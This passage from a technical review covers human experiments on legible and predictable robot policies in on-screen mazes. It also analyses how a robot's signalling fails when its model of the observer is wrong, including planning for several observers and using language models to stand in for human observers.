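Researchers have tested MDP policies on people much less often than in simulation. Simulated followers had an advantage over a person seeing a robot for the first time, because they either applied an inference rule close to the one the leader assumed or trained with the leader for thousands of episodes. The two main experiments with people, one on legibility and one on predictability, both used a robot in a maze on a computer screen.

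### Guessing the goal

Faria and colleagues tested the PoLMDP, the planner that scores legibility one action at a time, in a study presented as a guessing game. They recruited 150 people through Prolific, an online platform for academic research. Each participant watched ten short videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured areas, and had to name the area it was heading for as quickly as possible. One group saw a robot following the PoLMDP policy, and the other saw one following the optimal policy.

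| | PoLMDP policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 70% |
| Average time to answer | 15.67 s | 18.22 s |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

Picking areas at random would give the right answer 17% of the time, so people could already interpret the optimal robot's behavior fairly well. The legible robot halved the share of wrong answers.

The response times partly repeat the accuracy result, because Faria and colleagues counted a wrong answer as taking the full length of the video, so more mistakes raise a group's average time. If every video lasted 30 seconds and correct answers took 13.1 seconds in both groups, the averages would be 15.6 seconds for the legible robot and 18.2 for the optimal one, almost exactly the reported figures. If the videos lasted 20 seconds, the same averages would mean that correct answers took about 14.9 seconds for the legible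 robot and 17.5 for the optimal one. The averages alone therefore don't show whether the legible robot let people answer correctly any sooner.

The accuracy statistics also need a correction. The reported χ² of 48.9 is about what 1,500 independent answers would give, one for each participant and video. But one person's ten answers aren't independent, because an attentive person tends to do well on all ten. In the worst case, each participant would get every video right or every video wrong, leaving only 150 independent results. Dividing χ² by ten to account for this gives 4.9, which is still above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

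This calculation does not account for similarities between answers to the same video. If most of the gap came from a few mazes where the efficient routes to several areas overlap, the gap could be much smaller in other mazes.

Counting correct answers is also a coarse measure of belief. In the running example, an observer who always names the likelier goal is right as often after the slight left move as after the full one, although the slight move is much weaker evidence. Confidence ratings should help distinguish strong evidence from weak, and here they rose by only 0.3 points, from an already high level.

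There is less evidence for the legible MDP, only the initial results in *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments*. Faria and colleagues compared the two planners with each other only in simulation, so it is not yet known which one produces behaviour that people find easier to read.

### Guessing the next move

Lepers and colleagues tested predictability in the laboratory. Participants saw a maze, a robot and the robot's goal on a computer screen. At each step, they pressed an arrow key to predict the robot's next move. The robot then followed its policy, regardless of their prediction.

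Each participant went through seven mazes with each of three robots:

- a random-choice robot, which picked at random whenever several moves were optimal;
- a fixed-order robot, which also took only optimal moves but settled ties by a set order of preference, such as up before right;
- a predictable robot, which followed the policy with the fewest expected wrong guesses.

The robots had different colours, and participants knew that the behaviour would change from one robot to the next. The order of the robots varied between participants. Twenty people took part, four of them women, and the average age of the group was 29. Lepers and colleagues left one person out of the analysis of errors and response times because that person was extremely slow.

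The table gives the average number of wrong guesses per maze for the other 19. The random-choice and fixed-order robots always took the same number of steps.

| Maze | Steps, optimal robots | Steps, predictable robot | Errors, random-choice | Errors, fixed-order | Errors, predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 15 | 17 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| M2 | 13 | 13 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| M3 | 15 | 15 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
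| M4 | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| M5 | 16 | 16 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| M6 | 84 | 86 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| M7 | 29 | 29 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

In M6, a large maze with many small rooms, people guessed wrong about once in every 37 moves with the predictable robot, compared with once in eight with the fixed-order robot. The predictable robot needed only two extra steps.

Without M6, the errors total 19.3 for the random-choice robot, 7.1 for the fixed-order robot and 8.0 for the predictable one. (These figures are sums of the paper's rows, which do not match its printed totals.) In the other mazes, a robot that broke ties consistently was therefore at least as easy to predict as one that planned for the observer, and it never left the shortest path. Lepers and colleagues designed M6 so that a fixed order would help people as little as possible. The result shows that planning for predictability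 can help a great deal in some mazes, but the experiment does not show how common such mazes are.

Lepers and colleagues attribute the fixed-order robot's better results in M3 and M5 to the predictable robot having two equally good routes there and being free to take either. More generally, they think people quickly learned the fixed-order robot's preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment drew one of four preference orders for each maze, so a preference learned in one maze might not hold in the next. People may instead have learned the simpler rule that the robot keeps going straight, which is a good guess in every maze because, whatever its order, this robot crosses a room from corner to corner along the walls and turns only once.

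The mistakes are consistent with this interpretation. Even with the predictable robot, participants tended to guess wrong when it changed direction. Some errors came where only one move made sense, often just after another wrong guess. Participants said afterwards that they had planned several key presses ahead and couldn't correct themselves in time when the robot did something else.

Response times mostly agree with the error counts. Depending on the maze, people took an average of 438 to 601 milliseconds per move for the random-choice robot, 334 to 437 for the fixed-order robot and 310 to 376 for the predictable one. The gap between the fixed-order and predictable robots was again largest in M6, where the averages were 437 and 310 milliseconds.

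A fast answer does not always mean an easy judgement. In corridors, many participants answered in under 150 milliseconds. Lepers and colleagues treat answers this fast as reflexes that the person can no longer correct. These participants had chosen their answer before the robot reached the cell. Looking ahead like this helps someone working beside a real robot as long as the robot does what they expect, but it makes an unexpected turn more disruptive.

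### Predictable behaviour that still surprises

A robot can be easy to predict without seeming predictable. Lepers and colleagues report that Schadenberg and colleagues distinguish a robot's behavioural predictability, which is how well people actually predict it, from its attributed predictability, which is how predictable people judge it to be. Schadenberg's team studied people's reactions to a social robot with hand-coded behaviour, in some cases showing them what the robot was responding to and in others hiding it.

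Lepers and colleagues measured both. After finishing the seven mazes with a robot, participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Random-choice | Fixed-order | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| This robot was easy to anticipate | 3.75 | 4.85 | 5.35 |
| Its decisions seemed generally logical | 4.90 | 5.80 | 5.25 |
| Some of its decisions surprised me | 5.40 | 5.10 | 4.50 |

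The ratings for anticipation follow the overall number of errors, but the ratings for surprise do not. Across all seven mazes, the predictable robot reduced wrong guesses by two thirds compared with the random-choice robot, from 32.1 to 10.3, yet people still tended to agree that some of its decisions had surprised them. Many said its first choice of route was surprising, particularly in M6 and when they had already seen both other robots.

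One would expect this from the planner's objective, which counts only wrong guesses and so allows an odd move that prevents more of them later. A person may remember the single strange turn at the start better than a few small prediction errors later, when either move would have been reasonable.

The fixed-order robot had the highest average rating for logic, probably because it always took a shortest path. But when participants ranked the robots directly, 11 of 20 called the predictable robot the most logical and 7 chose the fixed-order one. Six ranked the predictable robot last and 3 ranked the fixed-order robot last, a division of opinion about the detours that the averages don't show. For ease of anticipation, the predictable robot came first in 11 of 19 complete rankings and the fixed-order robot in 7.

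None of these differences in ratings is very secure. Lepers and colleagues treat two averages as different when their error bars (one standard error) do not overlap. This test is lenient, because for two independent groups with equal standard errors, the bars stop overlapping at a p-value of about 0.16. It is also the wrong test here, because the same people rated all three robots, and the bars do not measure how consistently each person rated one robot above another.

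### The limits of watching a maze

On-screen mazes are good for isolating the effect of a policy. Viewers see the same walls and goals while only the robot's choices differ, and the experimenter can count exactly how many steps each policy takes and how many guesses it improves. This makes mazes well suited to testing the claim that planning for an observer can change what people infer in the intended direction.

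The experiment can't establish whether predictability was worth the extra steps, because a wrong guess had no consequences for the viewer. In M6, the predictable robot took two more steps than the fixed-order one and prevented 7.8 errors, which is worthwhile if each error is worse than about a quarter of an extra step. In M1, it also took two more steps than the fixed-order robot but prevented no errors. A person carrying boxes through the same corridors might lose ten steps by guessing wrong, or none if the robot is too far away to affect them. Studies in which the person also had a job to do, such as Lo and colleagues' guidance task, come closer to measuring the value of predictability.

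The viewers also had unusual help. Guessing was their only task, so they were paying attention, and they saw the whole maze from above. In the PoLMDP study they had a list of six possible goals, and in the predictability study they knew the goal. Faria had failed moves leave the robot in place partly because participants knew it could only move up, down, left or right and might have found a diagonal slip strange.

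Viewpoint alone can change how legible a movement is. Faria describes a waiter robot that reaches towards two people standing close together, each of whom thinks it is about to fill their glass. He defines a movement's legibility for a group as its average legibility from each person's position. In a separate study with people, movements planned this way made the robot's intentions clearer than movements planned for a single viewer. *Through the Clutter* reports an in-person study of two legible motion planners on Baxter robots, in cluttered and uncluttered surroundings. Both studies concern robot arm movements, so they do not test MDP policies.

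### Letting people answer "neither"

Viewers who choose from a list of goals cannot conclude that the robot is doing something else entirely. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment that allowed this conclusion. The setting resembled Sreedharan and colleagues' office grid, with coffee and mail as the possible goals. Each participant saw the beginning of one plan and guessed the robot's goal. The robot could not go back, so once it had moved far enough right, it could reach only the coffee.

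The experimenters gave participants two reasons to doubt that the coffee and the mail were the only goals. The instructions said that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included two smaller objects, a plant and a bin, that the instructions did not mention. Participants who saw the robot go far to the right concluded that its goal was neither the coffee nor the mail, so the path was not legible to them.

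This result supports the view that people stop treating a detour as a signal when it becomes too strange. The test was fairly lenient, however, because the experimenters had suggested other tasks and put other objects in the picture. It shows that people will use a third explanation when one is available. Measuring how often they would think of one unprompted, and how large a detour has to be before they do, would require varying both the hint and the length of the detour.

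### People who need something from the robot

Sometimes a person needs to know what the robot has already done. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) considers a robot that helps someone who can see only part of its work. In one scenario, the robot moves a medical kit, and the person needs to learn where the kit ends up but not where it was before. If the robot helps entirely out of sight, the person may never realise there is anything to benefit from.

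Two user studies compared the robot's baseline behaviour with behaviour that contained one extra legible action. Of 31 participants in the first study, 6 thought the baseline robot was helping, and 25 thought so when it took the extra action. In the second study, the numbers were 6 and 24 out of 27. Participants in the first study also rated their own workload as much lighter when the robot took the extra action, averaging 5.96 instead of 3.22 on a scale where 1 meant very hard.

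A single extra action raised the proportion from about one person in five to more than four in five, a far larger gain for the effort than any in the maze studies. The comparison somewhat overstates the action's benefit. Participants judged illustrated scenarios instead of working with a robot, and help was among the answers they could choose. The workload test was paired, so the same people rated both behaviours and could see the contrast between them. Still, these features don't easily explain such a large gap. It seems clear that the extra action made such a difference because people had no other way of learning about the help, whereas a viewer of an optimal robot in a maze sees plenty of evidence about its goal.

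The most recent of these studies, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), deals with systems in which the observer steers and the robot assists according to its estimate of the observer's goal. The observer cannot see this estimate directly, but if the robot's movement reveals it, the observer can correct a wrong estimate early and relax when it is right.

In a two-dimensional simulation, participants used the system with the legibility setting at 0, 5 and 10. Compared with 0, settings of 5 and 10 helped participants predict the robot and significantly reduced how much they had to steer. Raising the setting from 5 to 10 made no significant difference in pairwise comparisons of clarity or in the amount of steering. Less steering is an ambiguous sign of success, since people also steer less when a robot commits so firmly to a goal that they have little left to do.

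Some participants found the robot overly assertive at the strongest setting and preferred the middle one, even though it was slightly less clear. They understood the robot well enough but disliked being pushed, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's participants had objected to very exaggerated movements because they no longer understood them.

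## When the assumed observer model is wrong

A planner takes a detour because its observer model predicts a useful change in the observer's belief. If the real observer draws inferences differently, the detour still reduces task return by the same amount, but the belief may change less than predicted or in the wrong direction. The amount of harm depends on which part of the model is wrong.

### Six kinds of error

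In the table, the robot always plans for the observer from the running example, who considers only A and B, gives them equal probability and assumes β = 1. Each row after the first describes a real observer who differs from that model in one respect.

| Real observer | Belief in A after a left move | Belief in A after a straight move |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons as the planner assumes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
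| Thinks the robot very sloppy (β = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Also considers a goal C | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Thinks left is a reasonable way to B | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sees only the right side of the floor | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Has learned the robot's habits | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Knows that the robot always signals | 1.00 | Undefined |

A wrong β weakens the signal, but a wrong map or a blocked view can remove it entirely. In the rows for the wrong map and the blocked view, the observer has the same belief after a left move as after a straight one.

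Observers often have the wrong idea of what a robot can do. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it can move. Someone who doesn't know this may find both actions pointless, but a planner that assumed the observer knew would count them as normal.

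Missing goals are harder to rule out than a wrong β, because the designer has to guess the observer's whole set of hypotheses instead of one number. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* explicitly assumes that the observer has a set of hypotheses about the robot and doesn't know which is true, but the designer may not have listed the same hypotheses.

The observer in the sixth row treats the softmax probabilities as if they summed up four earlier trips to A. The observer then watches four more trips, sees the robot go left each time and learns afterwards that the goal was A. The observer's estimate of the probability that a robot bound for A moves left rises from 0.26 to 0.63, so a left move becomes stronger evidence for A. But a straight move now suggests B, so a robot bound for A misleads the observer if it goes straight to save a unit of task return.

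The last row shows the case described earlier, in which the observer knows that the robot always signals, so a straight move fits neither goal. Miura and Zilberstein use the term "keyhole setting" for the usual assumption that the acting agent is unaware of being watched.

### Two detours that fail

In the sloppy-robot row (β = 0.1), a robot bound for A goes left with probability 0.34 and one bound for B with probability 0.28. Because these probabilities are close, a left move raises the belief in A only to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.28), or 0.55.

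Suppose the observer weight w is 5 and the belief counts once. Under the assumed observer model, the detour to the left loses one unit of task return and adds 1.9 to the observer term. With the actual observer, it adds only 0.25. Going left is therefore worthwhile only if w is above about 20, rather than above 2.63 as the assumed model implies.

A β of 0.1 is extreme compared with Baker and colleagues' best fits, which ranged from 0.5 to 5, although the comparison is rough because β depends on the units of cost. At β = 0.5, the belief is 0.73 and the threshold for w is 4.3. In this two-goal example, an error in β alone cannot make the left move misleading, because that move favours A at every positive β.

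A left move can lower the observer's belief in A if the observer also considers a random robot. Suppose the planner assumes β = 1, while the real observer assumes β = 5 and gives A, B and the random type equal prior probability. A robot with β = 5 heading for A would almost never go left, so after a left move this observer assigns probability 0.98 to the random type and 0.02 to A, compared with 0.43 to A after a straight move.

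Another observer also considers a third goal, C, and gives all three goals equal probability. The Q* values for C are −4 for left, −5 for straight and −8 for right.

| First move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability if the goal is C | Belief in A | Belief in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Left | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

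The robot gives up one unit of task return, and the observer ends up believing something false. If a teammate acts on the most likely goal, as in the earlier team example, a straight move sends them to A half the time, but a left move always sends them to C, so signaling does more harm here than not signaling.

The mistake matters even if the observer thinks C is unlikely. With a prior of 0.05 for C and the rest split equally between A and B, the observer's belief in A is 0.21 higher after a left move than after a straight move, a little over half of the 0.38 difference that the planner predicts. Once the prior for C exceeds about 0.15, the observer's belief in A is lower after a left move than after a straight move.

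Rewarding explicability wouldn't reveal the problem. It guards against behaviour that no goal explains, and C explains the left move very well.

### Tests that tell the planner about the error

Several experiments vary what the observer sees or how the observer reasons, but most of them give the planner the correct observer model, so they don't test what happens when that model is wrong.

Persiani and Hellström simulated observers who missed up to 80% of a plan's actions and parameters, but their algorithm evaluated each plan after applying the same loss of information. It therefore chose plans for a poorly informed observer, which is a different problem from having the wrong model of the observer. They acknowledge that where the two models differ in general, a proper evaluation would need a learning phase to align them.

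Similarly, in the partly hidden mazes of Lepers and colleagues, the planner had the new probability when the observer's chance of noticing the agent in a visible cell fell from 1 to 0.5. The agent also had access to the observations the observer had received. It changed its route sensibly because it had this information.

A direct test would plan with one probability that the observer is watching and evaluate with another. In the running example, suppose the planner assumes the observer always watches, but they look away half the time and learn nothing when they do. A left move then raises the average belief in A to 0.69 instead of 0.88, and the threshold for w doubles to 5.3. Researchers could run this test on existing mazes without recruiting participants.

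Faria and colleagues came closer to a real test by scoring the PoLMDP and the legible MDP on each other's measure of legibility. But both measures use the same map, goals and action values, so the lack of a significant difference provides no evidence about an observer who has goal C in mind.

### Where people departed from the model

Tests of these observer models with people have given mixed results. The PoLMDP assumes an observer who ignores everything before the latest move. People do not ignore it, yet viewers identified the robot's goal more often with the PoLMDP's policy than with the optimal policy, so a simplified model can evidently be good enough. However, the study drew its videos from a pool of 37 for each policy and reports averages, so it does not show whether the legible policy misled people in particular mazes.

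An earlier experiment that Faria and colleagues recount did find such cases. A robot served water to groups of three people, who did not know in what order it would serve them. Legible movements led to better collaboration than efficient ones, which sometimes confused people so much that they got in each other's way. But some of the legible movements also caused confusion because the robot had planned them for the wrong viewpoint, and from where a person sat, the arm seemed to be heading for someone else. The experiment involved arm movement rather than MDP planning, but an MDP agent could make the same mistake wherever walls or distance change what the observer sees.

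The predictability experiment provides the clearest measurement. Lepers and colleagues computed how many wrong guesses their observer model would make in each maze, then had people guess the same robots' moves. M6 is the large maze with many small rooms.

| Robot | Predicted errors, M6 | Actual errors, M6 | Predicted errors, other six mazes | Actual errors, other six mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
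| Random-choice | 10.5 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Fixed-order | 10.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 7.1 |
| Predictable | 2.7 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 8.0 |

(The figures for the six mazes are again sums of the paper's rows.)

In M6, the model's error predictions were nearly right for the fixed-order and predictable robots. In the other mazes, it predicted almost twice as many errors as people made with the fixed-order robot. The modelled observer keeps guessing at random between equally good moves, whereas people learned the robot's regular pattern.

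Because of this error, the model's ranking of the two robots was wrong. The model predicted that people would make 2.4 fewer wrong guesses over the six ordinary mazes with the predictable robot than with the fixed-order one, but they made 0.9 more. It also predicted that the predictable robot's detour in M1 would prevent 0.5 wrong guesses, but the detour prevented none.

The model also predicts no wrong guesses in a cell with only one good move, so it did not predict the errors people made at turns in such cells. In M1, people also responded more slowly for several cells after an unexpected move. The modelled observer starts afresh at every step, so a surprise counts as one error and does not affect later steps.

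A wrong β cannot explain any of this, because β does not affect the reward for action predictability. Removing β from the observer model made the planner robust to errors in β, but not to people's ability to learn or lapses in attention.

### Observers who expect a signal

Finally, the observer model can be wrong about whether the observer knows that the agent is signalling. Milli and Dragan (2019) studied this with the roles reversed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, where a person acts and a robot infers the person's reward from their behaviour. A literal person simply does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses behaviour that teaches the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

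In one example, a person shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.5 belief that the grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal lowers this belief to 0.33, while one that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If the grass is allowed and the person was literal but happened to take the pavement, the second robot has wrongly ruled out that the grass is allowed.

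The paper proves that this asymmetry holds in any game in which both sides receive the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Each inequality follows from one assumption:

- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so a pedagogic person does at least as well with R₁ as with R₀.
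- H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is literal.
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so a literal person does at least as well with R₀ as with R₁.

An observer who is unsure whether the agent is signalling is therefore safer assuming that it isn't. The designer of a legible robot controls the actor instead of the observer. In the same ranking, the signalling actor H₁ does at least as well as the literal actor H₀ with either observer, so within this framework the designer has no reason to stop the robot from signalling just because the observer knows about it.

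The argument transfers only partly. Milli and Dragan let the person be imperfect, provided that teaching is an improvement, but require the robot to respond optimally. With the roles swapped, the human observer has to respond optimally. The ranking also covers only observers who best respond to one of the two actors. An observer who has goal C in mind best responds to neither, and a signal can make matters worse for them, as the running example shows.

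Milli and Dragan checked the theory against demonstrations by 60 people in small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robot had eight possible reward functions to choose from. In half the conditions, people earned only their own points. In the other half, they also earned the points a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. In these teaching conditions, people more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

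As the theory predicts, a pedagogic robot watching literal people identified the reward less often than a literal robot watching teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that this happened because people varied in how much they taught, which reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. A poor fit is not an obvious explanation, since the model of teaching came from cognitive science and its parameters had been chosen to match these demonstrations.

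A robot actor can avoid this variation by signalling consistently, but its observers may still differ in whether they expect signals. Milli and Dragan measured inferences made by robots, so their data cannot show how human observers would cope.

### Planning for several observers at once

When it is unclear how the observer reasons, a planner can assign a probability to each of several observer models. The table shows task return plus five times the belief in A for three of the observers above.

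| Real observer | Straight | Left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as the planner assumes | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Thinks the robot very sloppy (β = 0.1) | −1.5 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Also considers a goal C | −1.9 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

If only the first and last kinds of observer are possible, a planner that maximises the average should go left when it gives the first a probability above about two thirds. A designer therefore needs some idea of how common each kind of observer is, but doesn't need to know the observer exactly.

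Planning for several observer models in a legible MDP requires tracking one belief for each model. The result is still an MDP, but its size grows quickly with the number of models. With two goals and a grid spacing of 0.1, one observer model needs 11 belief points for each state of the task, and three need 1,331. With a PoLMDP, the planner can instead average the legibility scores from the different models and solve one MDP of the original size, although it needs new action values for each model with a different map or goal.

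Neither method learns anything about the observer during the task. The agent could use an observer's reaction, such as stepping aside, to infer which model fits. Doing this requires something like an interactive POMDP, which is much harder to solve.

The same averaging applies when several people watch together. Faria's waiter robot, for instance, maximised average legibility over the viewers' positions. A detour that informs nine viewers but badly misleads one may still score well on average. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents DUBIOUS, a planner that accounts for multiple observers' limited visibility when choosing robot paths. It keeps the efficiency-based observer model of earlier work on legible motion, so it addresses differences in what observers see more than differences in how they reason.

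Worst-case planning protects the tenth person by choosing the action whose lowest value over all the observer models is highest. In the table, the worst value is −1.9 for straight and −3.7 for left, so the robot goes straight. It would also go straight if the only alternative to the assumed observer were the one with β = 0.1. The drawback is that the robot hardly ever signals. Adding one observer who isn't looking is enough to rule out the left move, because a detour reduces task return without informing that observer.

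A less cautious rule minimises the maximum regret, where regret is how far an action's value falls below that of the best action for a given observer. If the observer could be either the assumed one or the one with β = 0.1, the maximum regret is about 0.8 for going left and about 0.9 for going straight, so the robot signals by going left. If goal C is also possible, the maximum regret for going left rises to 1.8 and the robot goes straight. This rule seems a more reasonable response to uncertainty than never signalling, but its choice still depends on which observers the designer thought to include.

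There is little research on worst cases of this kind. Miura and Zilberstein mention related work on goal recognition design, in which designers change the environment so that agents cannot conceal their goals. The designers minimise worst-case distinctiveness, which is roughly how long an agent can act without revealing its goal. This worst case covers the agent's possible behaviour, so the method still needs an assumption about how the observer interprets that behaviour.

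Changing the environment can nevertheless reduce reliance on a delicate inference. If a barrier blocked the straight route in the running example, a robot bound for A would go left because that was its best move. The usual observer's belief in A would again be 0.88. An observer who also considers C would give A a probability of 0.44 instead of 0.26, still slightly less than the 0.50 for C. The barrier would add one unit of cost to every trip, including unobserved ones.

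### Learning how the observer reasons

Instead of guessing, a designer can ask people what they infer and fit an observer model to their answers. *SLOT-V* (2022) does this for robot arms, using supervised learning to replace the hand-written observer models it describes in earlier planners. The humanoid robot that learned legible reaching from its partners' reactions used no explicit observer model.

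Both results come from arm movements, where one person can judge many short motions. The idea of learning a model is easier to apply to MDPs than the trained models themselves. An MDP has far more combinations of state, goal and history, so a learned model would have to generalise from a small share of them.

An observer with β = 0.1 and one with the wrong map both give A a probability of 0.55 after a left move, so a designer who asks people only about left moves cannot tell the two apart. After a right move, the first gives A a probability of 0.45 and the second 0.14. To identify the problem, the designer therefore has to show people moves that a legible robot would never make.

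The form of the answers also affects how well they distinguish values of β. If people name the goal they think is more likely, an observer with β = 1 and one with β = 0.1 both answer "A" after every left move, so no number of answers can distinguish them. If people named each goal with probability equal to their belief in it, about ten answers would usually be enough to favour one value of β over the other by 20 to 1. Confidence ratings could distinguish the two with fewer answers if people use the scale consistently.

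An observer model that predicts well may still lead to poor inferences. Milli and Dragan found that a human model with higher predictive accuracy does not necessarily let the robot infer the reward more accurately. Their robot performed the same whether or not it estimated how pedagogic each person was.

One model can predict a robot's moves better than another and still be worse for inferring its goal. In the running example, suppose robots actually choose their first moves with the softmax probabilities at β = 1. One model assigns 0.70 to straight and 0.15 to each side move, whatever the goal. Another assigns a robot bound for A 0.966 to straight, 0.03 to left and 0.004 to right, with the side moves swapped for B. The first model predicts the moves better, with an average log score of −0.81 against −1.13. But inferring the goal depends on how a move's probability differs between goals,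 and in the first model it doesn't differ, so a left move leaves the belief in A at 0.50. The second model gives the correct belief, 0.88.

Planning adds a further risk because the planner selects whatever the learned model rates most highly. Suppose ten detours are equally legible and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The detour with the highest estimate will on average appear 0.15 more legible than it is. Designers should therefore test the planner's chosen behaviour with new people instead of relying on the model's accuracy on its training examples.

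### Language models in place of people

Verma and colleagues tested whether a robot could use a language model, instead of recruited people, to judge how a human observer would see its behaviour. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (hiding the goal). For each situation, the language model judged whether the observer would see the behaviour as that kind and then chose a reason. One hundred people, 20 for each setting, answered the same questions.

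GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo did very well on the plain descriptions, but their answers became unreliable when Verma and colleagues added irrelevant details. In one illustration, the robot wears a label saying the robot is not legible, in print too small for the observer to read, so the label should not affect a person's judgment of the robot's movement.

The good initial scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Each situation seems to have been an example of the behaviour being asked about, so a language model that tended to answer "yes" would have scored well without modelling the observer. A planner also needs the observer's degree of belief, here 0.50 after going straight and 0.88 after going left, to choose between the two actions.

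The models tested date from late 2023, and far more capable ones have appeared since, so newer models may not fail in the same ways. The testing method is still useful. A stand-in for human observers should give stable answers when irrelevant details change, because a planner that compares thousands of behaviours will find the ones the stand-in misjudges. It should also reproduce people's mistakes. People kept missing the robot's turns, so a language model that always predicted the robot's next move correctly would have been a poor substitute for them.

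### Limiting the loss

A designer who cannot find the right observer model can at least use the bounds described earlier to limit how much task return a wrong one loses. With a bound of 0.5 on the total loss, the robot in the running example cannot go left, whatever its observer model predicts.

The losses can be substantial. Lepers and colleagues report task return separately from the combined objective for their partly hidden mazes, where each step carried a penalty of 0.01.

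| Objective | Task return, observer-aware policy | Task return, task-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Legibility, visible cells seen half the time | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Explicability | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Action predictability | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| State predictability | −0.17 | −0.13 |

After allowing for the discount factor of 0.99, the legible agent took about two extra steps to the left goal and about eight to the middle one. Those steps would have been wasted if the observer had looked away or drawn a different conclusion. The explicable and action-predictable agents lost nothing measurable, so a wrong observer model would have barely hurt their task performance.

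A bound limits how much task return the agent loses, but not the harm caused by a false belief. With a bound of 1, the robot may still go left and convince the observer that it is heading for C. A tight bound also prevents signals that would have worked. Similarly, a high penalty on plan length removed almost all the gain in legibility in Persiani and Hellström's benchmark.

Another option is to correct the observer's model. Persiani and Hellström note that if the robot's model and the observer's differ enough, the observer may judge a supposedly legible plan illegible, and the robot may have to explain the difference. In the running example, telling the observer that left is a poor way to B would bring their belief in A back up from 0.55 to 0.88 after a left move.

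A robot that can explain its map could often just state its goal, which would make the detour unnecessary. Stating the goal helps the observer on only one trip, so it is most useful when they will see the robot once. Explaining the map is most useful when the same person will watch the robot many times, because a correct map helps them interpret every later trip too.
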